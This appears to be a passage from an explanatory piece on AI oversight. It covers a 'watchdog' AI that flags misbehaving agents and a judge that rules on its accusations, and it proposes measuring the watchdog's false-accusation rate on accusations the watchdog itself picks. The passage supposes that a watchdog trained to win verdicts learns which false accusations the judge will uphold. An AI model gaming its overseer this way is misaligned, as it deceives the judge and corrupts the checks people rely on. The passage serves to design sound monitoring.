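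An AI judge may also share the watchdog's blind spots. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data.

Training the watchdog to win favourable verdicts makes the problem worse, because it can learn which false accusations the manager will uphold. If the company measures *f* with randomly chosen false accusations, it may get 5% even though the rate for this watchdog's false accusations is much higher.

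The company should instead measure *f* on false accusations that the watchdog chooses to make. It could give the watchdog a large set of runs that engineers have already checked, collect the accusations it makes against innocent agents, and mix them with true ones for the manager to judge. About 200 false accusations would be enough to measure a rate of 5% to within three percentage points. If the watchdog flags 2% of innocent runs, it would have to read 10,000 of them to produce 200 false accusations. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it retrained the watchdog.
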